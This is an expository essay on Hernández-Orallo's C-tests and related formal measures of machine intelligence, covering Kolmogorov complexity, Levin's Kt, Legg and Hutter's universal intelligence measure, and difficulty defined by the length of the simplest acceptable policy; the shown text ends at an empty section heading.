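# Hernández-Orallo's C-tests: measuring intelligence with problems of computed difficulty

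## The original C-test: letter series graded by the programs that generate them

The C-test is an intelligence test made up of letter series. As in many IQ tests, the examinee sees the beginning of a series and has to supply the next letter. Unusually, the test's makers computed the difficulty of each question without using human results, from the size and running time of a computer program that prints the series. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, and Neus Minaya-Collado published the test in 1998, and Hernández-Orallo wrote a second account of it in 2000. The "C" stood for comprehension, which was central to their definition of intelligence.

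Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, reprints three of the series:

| Visible letters | Difficulty | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j | 9 | m |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x | 12 | g |
| c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | 14 | d |

The easiest series moves forward three letters at a time. The middle one alternates between two series, a, z, y, x, which runs backwards, and a, c, e, which skips every other letter, so g comes next. The hardest is awkward even when the answer is known. From its fourth letter on, it steps back two places, forward one, repeats a letter and then steps forward two, which gives d as the answer. But the opening c, a, b lacks the repeated letter that this cycle requires. Reprints from 2010 and 2012 have the same gap, so either the generating program enters its cycle late or an earlier printing dropped a letter.

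The C-test's designers wanted a test that did not use people as the standard. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, accept that IQ tests are quick and stable when people take them, but object that the tests are not based on a mathematical definition. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation, needs a human judge and yields no score. Psychologists usually estimate an item's difficulty from the results of the people who attempt it, so the estimate can change with the group. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, points out that this method cannot rate a question nobody has attempted. A letter series follows a rule that can be written as a program, and measuring the program gives a difficulty that does not depend on test results.

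In 2015 Hernández-Orallo returned to the test and asked how the same approach could grade interactive tasks, such as games. The answer depends on what the numbers 9, 12 and 14 measure.

### Program length and running time

Such a number is meaningful only relative to a reference machine, the universal computer on which the programs run and their length is measured. A universal computer can compute anything computable, given the right program. The C-test uses a minimal language modelled on a processor with very few instructions.

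The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on the reference machine. A long string of alternating ones and zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A string of coin flips almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it.

No procedure can compute K for every string. To be certain that a program is the shortest for a string, one would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those run forever without any sign that they will never stop. The classic proof is by contradiction. If some program could compute K, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But this second program is far shorter than a million bits, so it would have printed a string that no program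 that short can print. (If it is not that short, a larger number than a million will do.) In practice one can only approach K from above, by finding shorter programs without knowing whether an even shorter one exists.

Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, avoids the problem by charging for time as well as length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of l(p) + log t(p), over all programs p that print x

Here l(p) is the program's length in bits, t(p) is the number of steps it runs, and the logarithm is binary. Because t(p) counts the machine's steps rather than seconds, faster hardware doesn't change it. If a 6-bit program prints a series in 8 steps and a 5-bit program prints the same series in 64, the 5-bit program is better by K, which counts only length, but the 6-bit program is better by Kt, with 6 + 3 = 9 against 5 + 6 = 11.

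The time term makes Kt computable because it limits how long each program has to be run. Suppose the search has found a program with a value of 20. A 12-bit program can get a lower value only if it finishes in fewer than 256 steps, and a 15-bit program only if it finishes in fewer than 32. A program of 20 bits or more cannot get a lower value at all, so there are finitely many programs left to run, each for a finite time.

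Both measures still depend on the machine, since a rule that takes one instruction on one computer may take a page of them on another. The invariance theorem puts a limit on the disagreement. For any two universal machines there is a constant c such that their values of K differ by at most c, for every string whatsoever. The reason is that either machine can run an interpreter for the other, so a program written for the second will also run on the first once the interpreter stands in front of it. The constant is about as large as the interpreter. (A similar bound holds for Kt, with an allowance for the slower running of an interpreted program.)

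An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a string whose complexity runs to millions of bits. But for C-test items, almost any interpreter is longer than the whole range from 9 to 14, so the theorem leaves room for a second machine on which the hardest of the three series is simpler than a, d, g, j. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges this in 2015, when he credits the theorem with "some stability" only for values of K "that are not very small". The case for the C-test's ranking therefore has to rest on the simplicity of the chosen machine, which has very little that could favour one series over another, and on how well the ranking agrees with what people find hard.

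### Why Kt measures the effort of a search

The sum of the program's length and the logarithm of its running time comes from universal search, a method Levin devised for problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, such as finding the program behind a series.

The search goes in rounds. In round k, the searcher runs every program of length l up to k bits for 2^(k−l) steps and checks whether it has printed the series. In round 9, for example, each 3-bit program gets 64 steps, each 6-bit program gets 8, and each 9-bit program gets one. If no program has printed the series, the searcher doubles the number of steps for each program in round 10 and adds the 10-bit programs.

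If no valid program in the machine's language is the beginning of another, the fractions 2^(−l), added up over all programs, come to at most 1, so round k takes at most 2^k steps in total. A program of length l that needs t steps finishes in the first round whose number is at least l + log t. Since the limit on steps doubles each round, all the rounds up to that one together take less than twice the limit for the last. The search therefore finds the program in a time of order 2^l × t.

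The binary logarithm of 2^l × t is l + log t. Apart from rounding, universal search first reaches the program with the smallest such sum, and that sum is Kt. Each additional unit of Kt therefore doubles the amount of searching. Taken at face value, difficulty 9 corresponds to roughly 500 steps and difficulty 14 to about 16,000, or 32 times as many. Hernández-Orallo wrote in 2026 that this link with search is Kt's most important property, more so than its computability.

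Universal search, though, tries every program without using any prior knowledge, while a person who meets a, a, z, c, y, e, x has probably seen interleaved series before and looks for them early. Kt is therefore best understood as an upper bound on the effort, set by a solver with a good systematic method but no relevant knowledge. The mathematics doesn't determine how far below this bound a person's effort will fall, or whether the gap is the same for every series.

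### Building an item and excluding its rivals

The letter series in the C-test were generated by enumerating programs in the minimal language and running them. Many programs print the same series, and the least complex one found determines the series' difficulty, h. The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with length, so hard items take a lot of computation to generate.

A question with a computed difficulty can still be unfair, because any finite series has infinitely many continuations and a program exists for each of them. The theory of induction that Ray Solomonoff began in the 1960s deals with this by giving more weight to shorter programs, a formal version of Occam's razor. This works well when one program is clearly shorter than the others that fit. But when two programs of about the same length fit the visible letters and then diverge, length is not a good basis for choosing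 between them, and an examinee who picks the "wrong" one has made no mistake.

Hernández-Orallo illustrates this kind of case with the series a, b, b, c, c. The rule "the nth letter n times" gives one a, two b's and three c's, so the next letter is c. The rule "one a, then each letter twice" makes the next letter d. The two rules are about equally long, so the series cannot go into the test. By contrast, a, b, c, a can be included at a low difficulty, because every short program that fits it continues with b.

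A series that passes is called "unquestionable", meaning that no other rule of similar length fits the visible terms but continues them differently. A rule that gives the same next letter does not disqualify the series, and neither does a rule with exceptions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain that the test considered only "projectible" patterns, which account for every letter in the series.

Every series has a rival program that simply lists the visible letters and then adds any other letter. To be unquestionable, a series must have a rule that is clearly shorter than this list, so only compressible series qualify. The series a, d, g, j qualifies easily on this count. If each letter of a 26-letter alphabet takes 4.7 bits, listing its four letters and one more takes over 23 bits, while the rule has a difficulty of 9. A more complicated rule needs more visible letters before it is shorter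 than the list, and the extra letters also eliminate more of the other rivals. This is presumably why the three printed examples grow from four letters to seven to ten.

The filter removes much of the arbitrariness, but not all of it. Someone still has to decide how close in length a rival must be to count as similar, and a rule that is a close rival on one reference machine may be a distant one on another. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concede that the restrictions reduced both the dependence on the machine and the ambiguity between patterns but did not completely solve either problem.

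### Scoring

For each difficulty h the makers drew N series at random, every eligible series having the same chance. The hit ratio at h is the share of those N series that the examinee continues correctly. The score adds up the hit ratios over all difficulties from 1 to a maximum H, each multiplied by a weight:

score = sum over h of h^e × (hit ratio at h)

The exponent e sets how much more a hard item counts than an easy one. With e = 0 all difficulties count equally, and with e = 1 an item of difficulty 12 counts a third more than one of difficulty 9. Suppose an examinee has hit ratios of 0.9 at difficulty 7, 0.6 at difficulty 9 and 0.2 at difficulty 12. The score is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.7 with e = 0, and 7 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.2 = 14.1 with e = 1.

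The choice of e can affect which examinee scores higher. A second examinee with hit ratios of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 at the same difficulties also scores 1.7 for e = 0, but only 13.6 for e = 1. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, a longer version of the 2015 paper, Hernández-Orallo (2014) says the choice depends on whether the tester cares more about failures on easy tasks or successes on hard ones. But he finds it intuitive that hard problems should count at least as much as easy ones, which rules out a negative e.

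The test scores only the next letter, which an examinee can sometimes get without finding the whole rule. In the series of difficulty 12, anyone who notices that every second letter goes a, c, e will answer g without having to work out the rule for the other letters. The difficulty of 12 is that of the program that prints the whole series.

### How people did

Human volunteers took the test in much the same format as an IQ test. Their performance fell as the computed difficulty rose, and it correlated with their results on an IQ test, though Hernández-Orallo (2015) describes these findings as preliminary. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call the correlation "high", as do Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*. Neither account gives a coefficient or a sample size.

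The 2015 paper plots the human results for difficulties 7 to 14 but describes the hit ratio as "very small from difficulty 8 on". If that 8 is a value of h, people failed nearly everything in the test, including items as easy as a, d, g, j at difficulty 9, which is hard to believe. The 8 may instead refer to the eighth of the eight whole-number levels on the plot's axis, which is difficulty 14. The longer 2014 version has the same sentence and plot, and neither version makes clear which reading is correct.

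Even in this rough form, the link between difficulty and success is the more interesting of the two findings. The invariance theorem did not guarantee that a difficulty ranking made on one tiny machine would have any relation to how well people do, but apparently it does. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the rules themselves. If harder series are generally longer, as they are in the printed examples, some of the decline in success could come from having to remember ten letters rather than four.

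The correlation with IQ supports using the C-test on people but gives little reason to trust it for machines. The test's designers had planned to give it to other kinds of subject, but before they did, other researchers showed that fairly simple programs, written for the purpose, could score reasonably well on some standard IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as confirmation that the C-test covers perhaps only a part of intelligence. Series problems can be defended on the grounds that induction also requires other abilities, such as memory to store and match observations and deduction to check a hypothesis against them, but a program built for one type of question can bypass most of these.

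A more practical limit is that the examinee has to understand the instructions. In his 2000 account, Hernández-Orallo suggested that subjects without language could be given the exercises one at a time, with each guess followed by the right answer or by a reward or penalty. He did not develop the idea into a working test. Some years later, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built a full definition of machine intelligence on rewards.

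## Does the universal intelligence measure generalise the C-test?

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then express that definition as an equation. They take the setting from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each cycle, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy (the program that an agent follows) is always to guess one. If they are biased, another guess may do better, and the agent can find that out only by keeping track of the results.

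Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total never exceeds 1, and they add up the results over every such environment that a computer can simulate:

Υ(π) = sum over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each additional bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. These weights form the universal distribution. Equal weights are impossible, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want the test to reward agents for using Occam's razor. With this weighting, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average.

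Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low on this measure, since it can only play chess, and chess is a single environment with a tiny weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by 2^(−K), and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because both depend on K.

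### Passive and active environments

A letter series in the C-test continues in the same way whatever the examinee answers. Legg and Hutter call such an environment passive, and they call an environment active if it responds to the agent's actions. Solomonoff induction describes the ideal predictor for passive environments, and AIXI extends it to an ideal agent for active ones. Legg and Hutter suggest that one could view their universal intelligence measure as extending the C-test in the same way, from passive to active environments.

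Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, thought well of the C-test. As far as they knew, no other formal definition of intelligence had yet produced a usable test. Their main criticism was that the test is passive, whereas to succeed in the real world, they wrote, you have to be "more than an insightful spectator".

Hernández-Orallo at first accepted this view. In 2010 he and Dowe reprinted the comparison and called the C-test a "static precursor" of the newer measure. They agreed that active environments demand more of an agent, especially planning. In 2015 he challenged the view.

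### Where task and solution come apart

In the C-test, the tester runs a program to produce a series such as a, d, g, j, and the examinee has to find that program, or an equivalent one, to continue the series. The complexity of the task is therefore also the complexity of the solution, so the test's designers did not have to decide which of the two made an item hard.

An interactive task involves two programs, one that runs the environment and one that chooses the agent's actions, and they can differ greatly in complexity. For example, an environment could simulate a whole city and show the agent a new street corner in every cycle, while the agent has four buttons and earns the full reward whenever it presses the green one. The city might take a million bits to describe, while "always press green" takes only a few. According to Hernández-Orallo, the complexity of an environment is roughly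 an upper bound on the complexity of the policies that do acceptably well in it. (An agent with its own copy of the environment's program could, given enough time, work out good actions by simulation.) But there is no corresponding lower bound, as the city example shows.

Most people would call the city task easy. If it is, difficulty depends on the solution. Hernández-Orallo argues that this was already true of the C-test, but was hard to notice because the task and its solution coincide there. A proper generalisation would keep the C-test's sum over levels of difficulty and derive each task's difficulty from its solution. Legg and Hutter's sum has no levels of difficulty, and its weights come from the tasks rather than their solutions.

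Legg and Hutter had noticed that a complex environment need not be difficult. They describe a very complex environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and they say that a problem is difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. Hernández-Orallo adopted nearly the same definition in 2015. Legg and Hutter still weighted environments by their complexity, because they held that Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the environment. An agent that tries to understand its environment has to choose between models of the whole environment, including the parts that have no bearing on the reward. So they and Hernández-Orallo agree about what difficulty is but disagree about whether a test should be organised around it.

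### Splitting an average by difficulty

One can compare the two approaches directly by rewriting the average. Let p(μ) be the weight of task μ, whatever its source, and R(π, μ) the agent's expected result on it, from 0 to 1. Now choose a difficulty function, a rule that assigns each task a number h. The weight of a task is then the total weight of its level, p(h), times the task's share of that level, p(μ|h). Grouping the tasks by level gives

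sum over μ of p(μ) × R(π, μ) = sum over h of p(h) × Ψ_h(π)

where Ψ_h(π) is the agent's average result on tasks of difficulty h, with each task counted by its share p(μ|h). The total is the same for any difficulty function, since the step only changes the order of the additions. A plot of Ψ_h against h is an agent response curve. Psychologists draw similar curves for test items, with one item and people of varying ability; here there is one agent and tasks of varying difficulty.

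Two agents can have quite different curves and the same total. Take these invented results:

| | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 5 | Difficulty 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The curves cross at difficulty 5. If all three levels count equally, both agents score 1.5. If harder levels count more, as in a C-test with a positive exponent, B scores higher. If level h has weight 2^(−h), A scores 0.129 and B scores 0.094, almost entirely because of the easiest level. A single average hides the choice of weights, while the curves show what each agent can do at each level before any weights are chosen.

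### How much the easy tasks count

In the longer version of the paper, Hernández-Orallo works out what the universal distribution implies for p(h) if the difficulty of a task is simply its own complexity, K(μ). Every task at level h then has the same weight, 2^(−h). If the level contains N(h) tasks, its total weight is

p(h) = N(h) × 2^(−h)

The number of tasks at each difficulty depends on how the reference machine encodes its programs, given that no program may be the beginning of another. Under unary coding, a program is a row of ones followed by a zero, so there is exactly one program of each length. Difficulty 10 then gets 1/1024 of the weight, and all higher difficulties together get another 1/1024.

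More efficient codes give different results. Suppose programs consist of 4-bit characters, with one of the 16 characters reserved to mark the end. Each additional character makes 15 times as many programs possible but divides the weight of each by 16, so the total weight of a level falls by about 6% per character, or 1.6% per bit. At 100 bits it is still about 21% of its starting value. (Hernández-Orallo's plotted approximation applies the 6% to each bit, which would leave only 0.2% at 100 bits, but this doesn't match his own count of the programs.) With 12-bit characters the loss is one part in 4,096 per character, so the weight is almost the same at every level, even if that loss is applied to each bit.

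The weights cannot stay flat forever, because they add up to at most 1. Beyond some level, harder tasks must count for next to nothing. Hernández-Orallo objects to this because he would give hard problems at least as much weight as easy ones. His objection is mathematically sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on the coding. With 12-bit characters, the weight takes about 34,000 bits to fall by half, and he suggests that a maximum difficulty of 200 bits would be enough for any feasible agent, so all levels in that range would count nearly the same. He also cites an earlier proof that the average difficulty under the universal distribution is infinite. If the weights fell by a steady percentage, the average would be finite, so on a true universal machine they must in the long run decline more slowly than in any of these examples.

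For letter series, Legg and Hutter's weights can come close to those of a C-test in which all levels count equally, although this depends on the coding, not on the tester's choice. For interactive tasks, K(μ) places the million-bit city among the hardest under any coding, even though an agent can get full marks there by pressing one button. Universal intelligence extends the C-test to a much larger class of tasks, but it loses the C-test's link between a task's computed complexity and the effort of solving it.

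### Why the reference machine matters more for weights

Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant number of bits, which multiplies or divides each weight 2^(−K) by at most a constant factor. That factor can be large. If an environment's shortest program is ten bits longer on one machine than on another, its weight is about a thousand times smaller. Ten bits is a large difference for the shortest programs, which have the largest individual weights. Hernández-Orallo adds that a universal distribution can approximate any computable distribution arbitrarily closely, so the choice of machine "leads to virtually any performance measure".

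Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved how serious this is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing forever. They give this environment 99.9% of the weight and spread the remaining 0.1% over all computable environments in the usual way. The mixture is still a universal distribution, yet any agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999 and any agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001, whatever they do in the other environments. Reducing the usual weights to a thousandth is equivalent to making each program about ten bits longer, so a change that hardly affects large values of K can determine almost the entire score.

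A tester can use constructions of this kind to produce nearly any result. For an AIXI agent built on one machine, Leike and Hutter find another machine on which it scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1. A tester can also bring the score of any computable policy, even one that does nothing, as close to the maximum as they like by choosing a suitable machine.

The choice of reference machine matters less for passive prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors, because the predictor keeps seeing more of the sequence and can correct itself. But an agent that initially expects an action to lead to disaster may never try it, and so never learn otherwise. AIXI therefore lacks the guarantee that Solomonoff induction has, which weakens the analogy on which Legg and Hutter based their comparison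 with the C-test.

The C-test has the same problem, since its difficulties are small numbers too. But a shift of ten bits moves a letter series ten places along the scale, where a tester can at least see that something is odd. In a weighted sum, the same shift changes the task's weight about a thousandfold, and the tester can't see this from the total.

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter call their rigged machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that a machine and some trusted standard be able to imitate each other with short programs, but which machines count as natural would then depend on the standard chosen.

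### Sampling programs instead of grading them

How much this matters with an ordinary machine is partly an empirical question. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a working test by drawing programs at random. If one tosses a coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of length l is 2^(−l). Short programs therefore turn up more often automatically, and the tester only has to run the agent in each sampled environment and average the rewards, without calculating K.

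Legg and Veness adapted BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine. They added an instruction for random output and allowed each environment 1,000 steps of computation per cycle. One bit of every program decided whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. Most agents were tested on 10,000 sampled programs. In the longest runs, of 100,000 cycles, the ranking was as expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, then three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and finally a practical approximation to AIXI, which scored highest. The AIXI approximation did relatively worse in shorter runs because it learned slowly. The results changed little when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the tape or the order of observation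 and reward.

This is some evidence that a simple machine chosen in good faith gives sensible scores. It is limited, as the researchers acknowledge, because small changes to BF do not amount to a second machine. "Sensible" here also means that the scores matched what the researchers already believed about the agents, a check that is less useful when nobody knows the right order in advance.

Legg and Veness's sample also shows how much short programs dominate in practice. Of 200,000 usable programs, nearly 40% had ten symbols or fewer, though a significant share had 20 or more. Programs of fewer than five symbols made dull environments, while many of those with 30 looked incomprehensible. To save time, Legg and Veness used a sampler that concentrated on the groups of programs where an agent's scores varied most, then corrected the average for the uneven sampling. In a test of one of the Q-learning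 agents, this sampler cut the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer to about 20% and drew more of those with 20 to 40. Legg and Veness apparently learned less about the agent from the shortest environments than their number would suggest, which fits Hernández-Orallo's complaint about easy tasks.

The advantage of sampling is that it takes less computation. Legg and Veness point out that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test required running over 2 trillion programs. If the number keeps growing at the same rate, a 30-symbol program would require the square of that, about 4 × 10^24. They call such a calculation "completely intractable" for many of the programs in their own experiments. They therefore know the length of each program they draw but not the complexity of the task, because a much shorter program might produce the same environment. Their test can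 rank agents by average reward, but it cannot provide a reliable scale of task difficulty on which to plot an agent response curve.

Hernández-Orallo quotes this passage at length in the longer version of his paper and makes two replies. The first is that Legg and Veness are still discussing the complexity of environments, when the complexity of policies is what matters. The second is that the effort should go into preparing the items. A tester does this only once, before any agent sits the test, and so can spend a lot of time on it. Psychologists also put most of their work into finding good items, and they throw out those that fail to separate people or whose difficulty is in doubt. He argues that a test's being easy to produce is little benefit if every agent then has to go through thousands of useless tasks.

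The comparison with psychology is a good answer to the complaint that grading takes too much work, since a few dozen well-graded items could justify a lot of preparation if they are reused often. It doesn't answer the problem of exponential growth, because at some length the preparation becomes impossible. Switching to policies doesn't reduce the work either. To show that no simpler policy succeeds, a tester has to try the simpler ones in the environment, repeatedly if chance plays a part. Hernández-Orallo proposes his limit of 200 bits because a space of policies that large is so hard to search, but a tester who wants to certify an item near the limit has to search the same space. By 2026 Hernández-Orallo himself was describing the old enumeration as intractable, and he replaced it with a search guided by a language model.

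## Difficulty as the length of the simplest acceptable solution

An answer to a letter series is right or wrong, but most interactive tasks have results in between. An agent may collect 60% of the reward in a maze or win nine games out of ten. Before looking for the simplest solution, a tester therefore has to decide what counts as a solution. In 2015 Hernández-Orallo did this with a tolerance, written ε. A policy is acceptable for a task if its expected result is at least 1 − ε, where 1 is the highest result possible. The difficulty of the task is the length of its shortest acceptable policy:

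h(μ) = the smallest L(π), over all policies π whose expected result on μ is at least 1 − ε

Here L(π) is the length in bits of the policy's program on the reference machine. The tolerance applies to the expected result, so a policy that fails completely in one attempt out of ten is still acceptable at ε = 0.1 if it gets full marks in the other nine.

Hernández-Orallo considered stricter and looser definitions. One could require the best possible result, but then a tiny flaw disqualifies an excellent policy. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives an example in which the best policy has a complexity of 30, while others do almost as well with 14. One could also divide each policy's length by its result and take the lowest ratio, but an example in the longer version of the 2015 paper shows that this favours very short policies. A one-bit policy that scores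 0.42 has a ratio of 2.38, a two-bit policy that scores 0.78 has a ratio of 2.56, and longer policies cannot get below 2.38 even with a perfect score, so a policy that gets less than half the reward would determine the difficulty.

### How much the tolerance matters

Take an invented task whose best policies have 4, 9, 12 and 20 bits and expected results of 0.42, 0.78, 0.93 and 0.97.

| Tolerance ε | Result needed | Difficulty |
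|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |

The difficulty more than doubles between the first row and the last, yet Hernández-Orallo calls the value of ε "not so relevant". He argues that a tester can rescale the results of any task, so a single threshold, such as 0.5, would work for every task. This is correct for simple rescaling. Multiplying every result in the example by 5/9 gives the 12-bit policy a score of 0.52 and the 9-bit policy 0.43, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them as 0.9 did.

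The technical report *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) extends the claim to any transformation that keeps the results in the same order. The extended claim does not hold if the transformation applies to individual results. Suppose one policy always scores 0.8, while another scores 1 three times out of four and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.75. A threshold between these averages accepts only the first policy. Squaring every result lowers the first average to 0.64 and leaves the second at 0.75, so no threshold on the new scale accepts the first policy and rejects the second.

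Even where rescaling works, the tester still has to decide which scores are good enough. Multiplying by 5/9, for example, means deciding that 0.78 is not. This decision can also change which of two tasks is harder. Suppose a second task has a 10-bit policy that scores 0.96 and no shorter policy that scores above 0.5. At ε = 0.25 the second task is harder than the first, with a difficulty of 10 bits against 9, but at ε = 0.1 it is easier, with 10 bits against 12.

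Something similar happened in the 2013 paper, where Hernández-Orallo put agents into four cellular automata, rows of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. He used a related measure of difficulty, based on the chance that a sample of policies contains one close to the best. With 1,900 policies, rule 110 was the hardest of the four automata at zero tolerance, with a difficulty of 8.90, and the easiest at a tolerance of 0.25, with a difficulty of 3.10. Sampling explains part of this change. With 9,500 policies, the same increase in tolerance lowered rule 110's difficulty only from 12.42 to 8.87 and moved it from hardest to second hardest.

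Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) arrived at nearly the same definition in their work on language models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score, but they saw no principled way to choose one target, so they studied the whole trade-off between length and score. This seems the better practice. For the invented task above, it would mean reporting all four policies so that readers could apply whatever threshold they need.

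### Why an agent fails every task harder than its own length

Once the tester has fixed ε, an agent can be acceptable only on tasks whose difficulty is no greater than the length of its program. For example, suppose an agent with an 80-bit program is acceptable on some task. The task's difficulty is the length of its shortest acceptable policy, and the agent is one of the acceptable policies, so the difficulty is at most 80.

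An agent's response curve shows its average result at each difficulty, with each task scored 1 if the agent is acceptable on it and 0 if not. The curve is never higher than 1, and it is zero at difficulties greater than the agent's own length. If difficulties are whole bits starting at 1, the area under the curve is at most 80 for an 80-bit agent. A tester can therefore add up the results at every difficulty with a weight of 1. The total stays finite without the shrinking weights that Legg and Hutter's sum needs, and an agent that passes everything up to difficulty 40 and nothing harder scores twice as much as one that passes everything up to 20 and nothing harder.

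The proof depends on counting results as pass or fail. If the threshold is 0.9 and the tester averages the raw results instead, a short agent could score 0.85 at every difficulty level, and the area would be infinite. The bound is also very loose for large agents. A one-gigabyte program is eight billion bits long, so the theorem allows it to pass tasks far beyond any difficulty a tester could certify.

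Hernández-Orallo also tried a version that includes every acceptable policy, since a task with many short solutions should be easier than a task with only one. It sums 2^(−2L) over all the acceptable policies, takes the binary logarithm and multiplies by −1/2. A single acceptable policy of 12 bits gives a difficulty of 12, as before, while sixteen such policies give 10. The bound still holds, because extra solutions can only lower the difficulty. He set this version aside because it is more complicated.

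### Tasks where anything works, or nothing does

Some tasks give a good result whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo calls them "heaven" tasks, and they have the lowest difficulty, 1, because even the shortest policy is acceptable. In "hell" tasks, every policy does too badly to be acceptable, so their difficulty is infinite and they never appear on the response curve.

Randomness can make a task's difficulty infinite even when its best policy is very simple. In Legg and Hutter's coin-guessing task with fair coins, even the best policy is right only half the time, so no policy is acceptable for any tolerance ε below 0.5. In a companion paper from the same conference, *Stochastic Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) instead measures the tolerance from the best average that any policy can achieve, which makes the coin task easy.

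Hernández-Orallo counts an agent that acts at random as simple, and so treats a task as easy if random behaviour is acceptable. This makes sense on a machine with an instruction for tossing a coin, since the agent's program needs only that instruction and a loop, even though a long list of random moves has a very high Kolmogorov complexity.

### Choosing tasks of the same difficulty

In the C-test, every eligible series at a given level had the same chance of selection. This is impossible for a test that includes all interactive tasks, because infinitely many of them can share a solution. For example, "always press green" gets full marks in a simulated city of any size, and if infinitely many cities had equal probabilities of selection, each probability would have to be zero.

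Hernández-Orallo prefers to use the universal distribution within each difficulty level. Each task μ of difficulty h gets a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which the tester divides by the total for that level so that the weights add up to 1. Short tasks still get most of the weight, but only among tasks of equal difficulty.

His alternative is to choose the solution first. There are finitely many policies of length h, so the tester can pick one uniformly at random and then draw a task that it solves, again weighting each task μ by 2^(−K(μ)). Hernández-Orallo warns against weighting a task by its complexity given the solution, because tasks that are easy to describe from their own solution would then be drawn most often, and the notion of difficulty would be "completely mangled".

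As he writes the formula, the alternative also admits every task that the chosen policy solves, including tasks that a much shorter policy solves too. If a heaven task, which every policy solves, has a weight of 2^(−10), its share is at least one in 1,024 for every policy and at every level. Even the simplest agent would then score above zero at each level, and its total would be infinite. To fix this, the tester must discard any task with a shorter acceptable policy, which means searching through the shorter policies first. Hernández-Orallo thinks the method is worthwhile only if it makes a test easier to construct.

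Both methods still depend on the reference machine, which determines the lengths of the policies, and therefore the difficulties, as well as which tasks dominate within a level. But a rigged machine can distort these scores less than it can distort Legg and Hutter's sum. Leike and Hutter's environment, in which the first action decides everything, has a very short solution, so it would fall in a low level. Even with 99.9% of the universal distribution, it could dominate only that level, and if each level has a weight of 1, it could add at most 1 to an agent's score. A tester who wanted a particular result would have to rig many levels.

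### A search program that solves nearly everything

Measuring difficulty by length alone can understate it when an agent has many attempts at a task. A short program can try every possible policy in turn, test each one for as long as necessary and then keep using the best it has found. Given unlimited attempts, its early failures don't affect the average, so it is acceptable on any task that has an acceptable policy and allows recovery from mistakes.

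Hernández-Orallo notes in the technical report that the length of the search program is an upper limit on the difficulty of all these tasks. If the program has 300 bits, translating between languages has a difficulty of at most 300, however long a proper translation program would be. He lists translation, the video game Pac-Man and the visual puzzles called Raven's matrices among the tasks for which general search could be the shortest policy. With a single attempt and no memory of earlier ones, the program cannot search this way, so the same task can have a very different difficulty.

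### Hard games with few rules

Brute force causes a related problem within a single game. An environment's complexity sets a rough upper limit on the complexity of its simplest acceptable solution, because a policy can simulate every line of play. Hernández-Orallo proved this limit for deterministic environments in 2013. The full limit also includes the complexity of the number of steps in an episode and a constant for the brute-force routine, which is the same for every game.

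This does not fit well with Hernández-Orallo's remark at the end of the 2015 paper that, at a high level of difficulty, the tester is free to look for the simplest task. He compares this to inventing a difficult game with few rules. By his own definition, however, a game's difficulty cannot be much greater than the length of its rules, provided someone can play it acceptably. If the brute-force routine and the number of steps together take 150 bits, a game of difficulty 1,000 needs a description of at least 850 bits. An opponent with a long program could supply the missing bits, because the opponent is part of the environment, but then the complexity would come from the opponent rather than the rules.

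Such games are hard because of the amount of computation they require. For sudoku, the technical report gives exhaustive search as the shortest policy, and an efficient solver only when running time also counts. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, describes the same trade-off more generally. A short program may need an enormous amount of computation, and reducing it can require a much longer program. Sunehag mentions a neural network that learned from a chess engine's evaluations and can play strongly without searching. The network's weights hold information that a brute-force player would have to recompute.

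### Charging for running time

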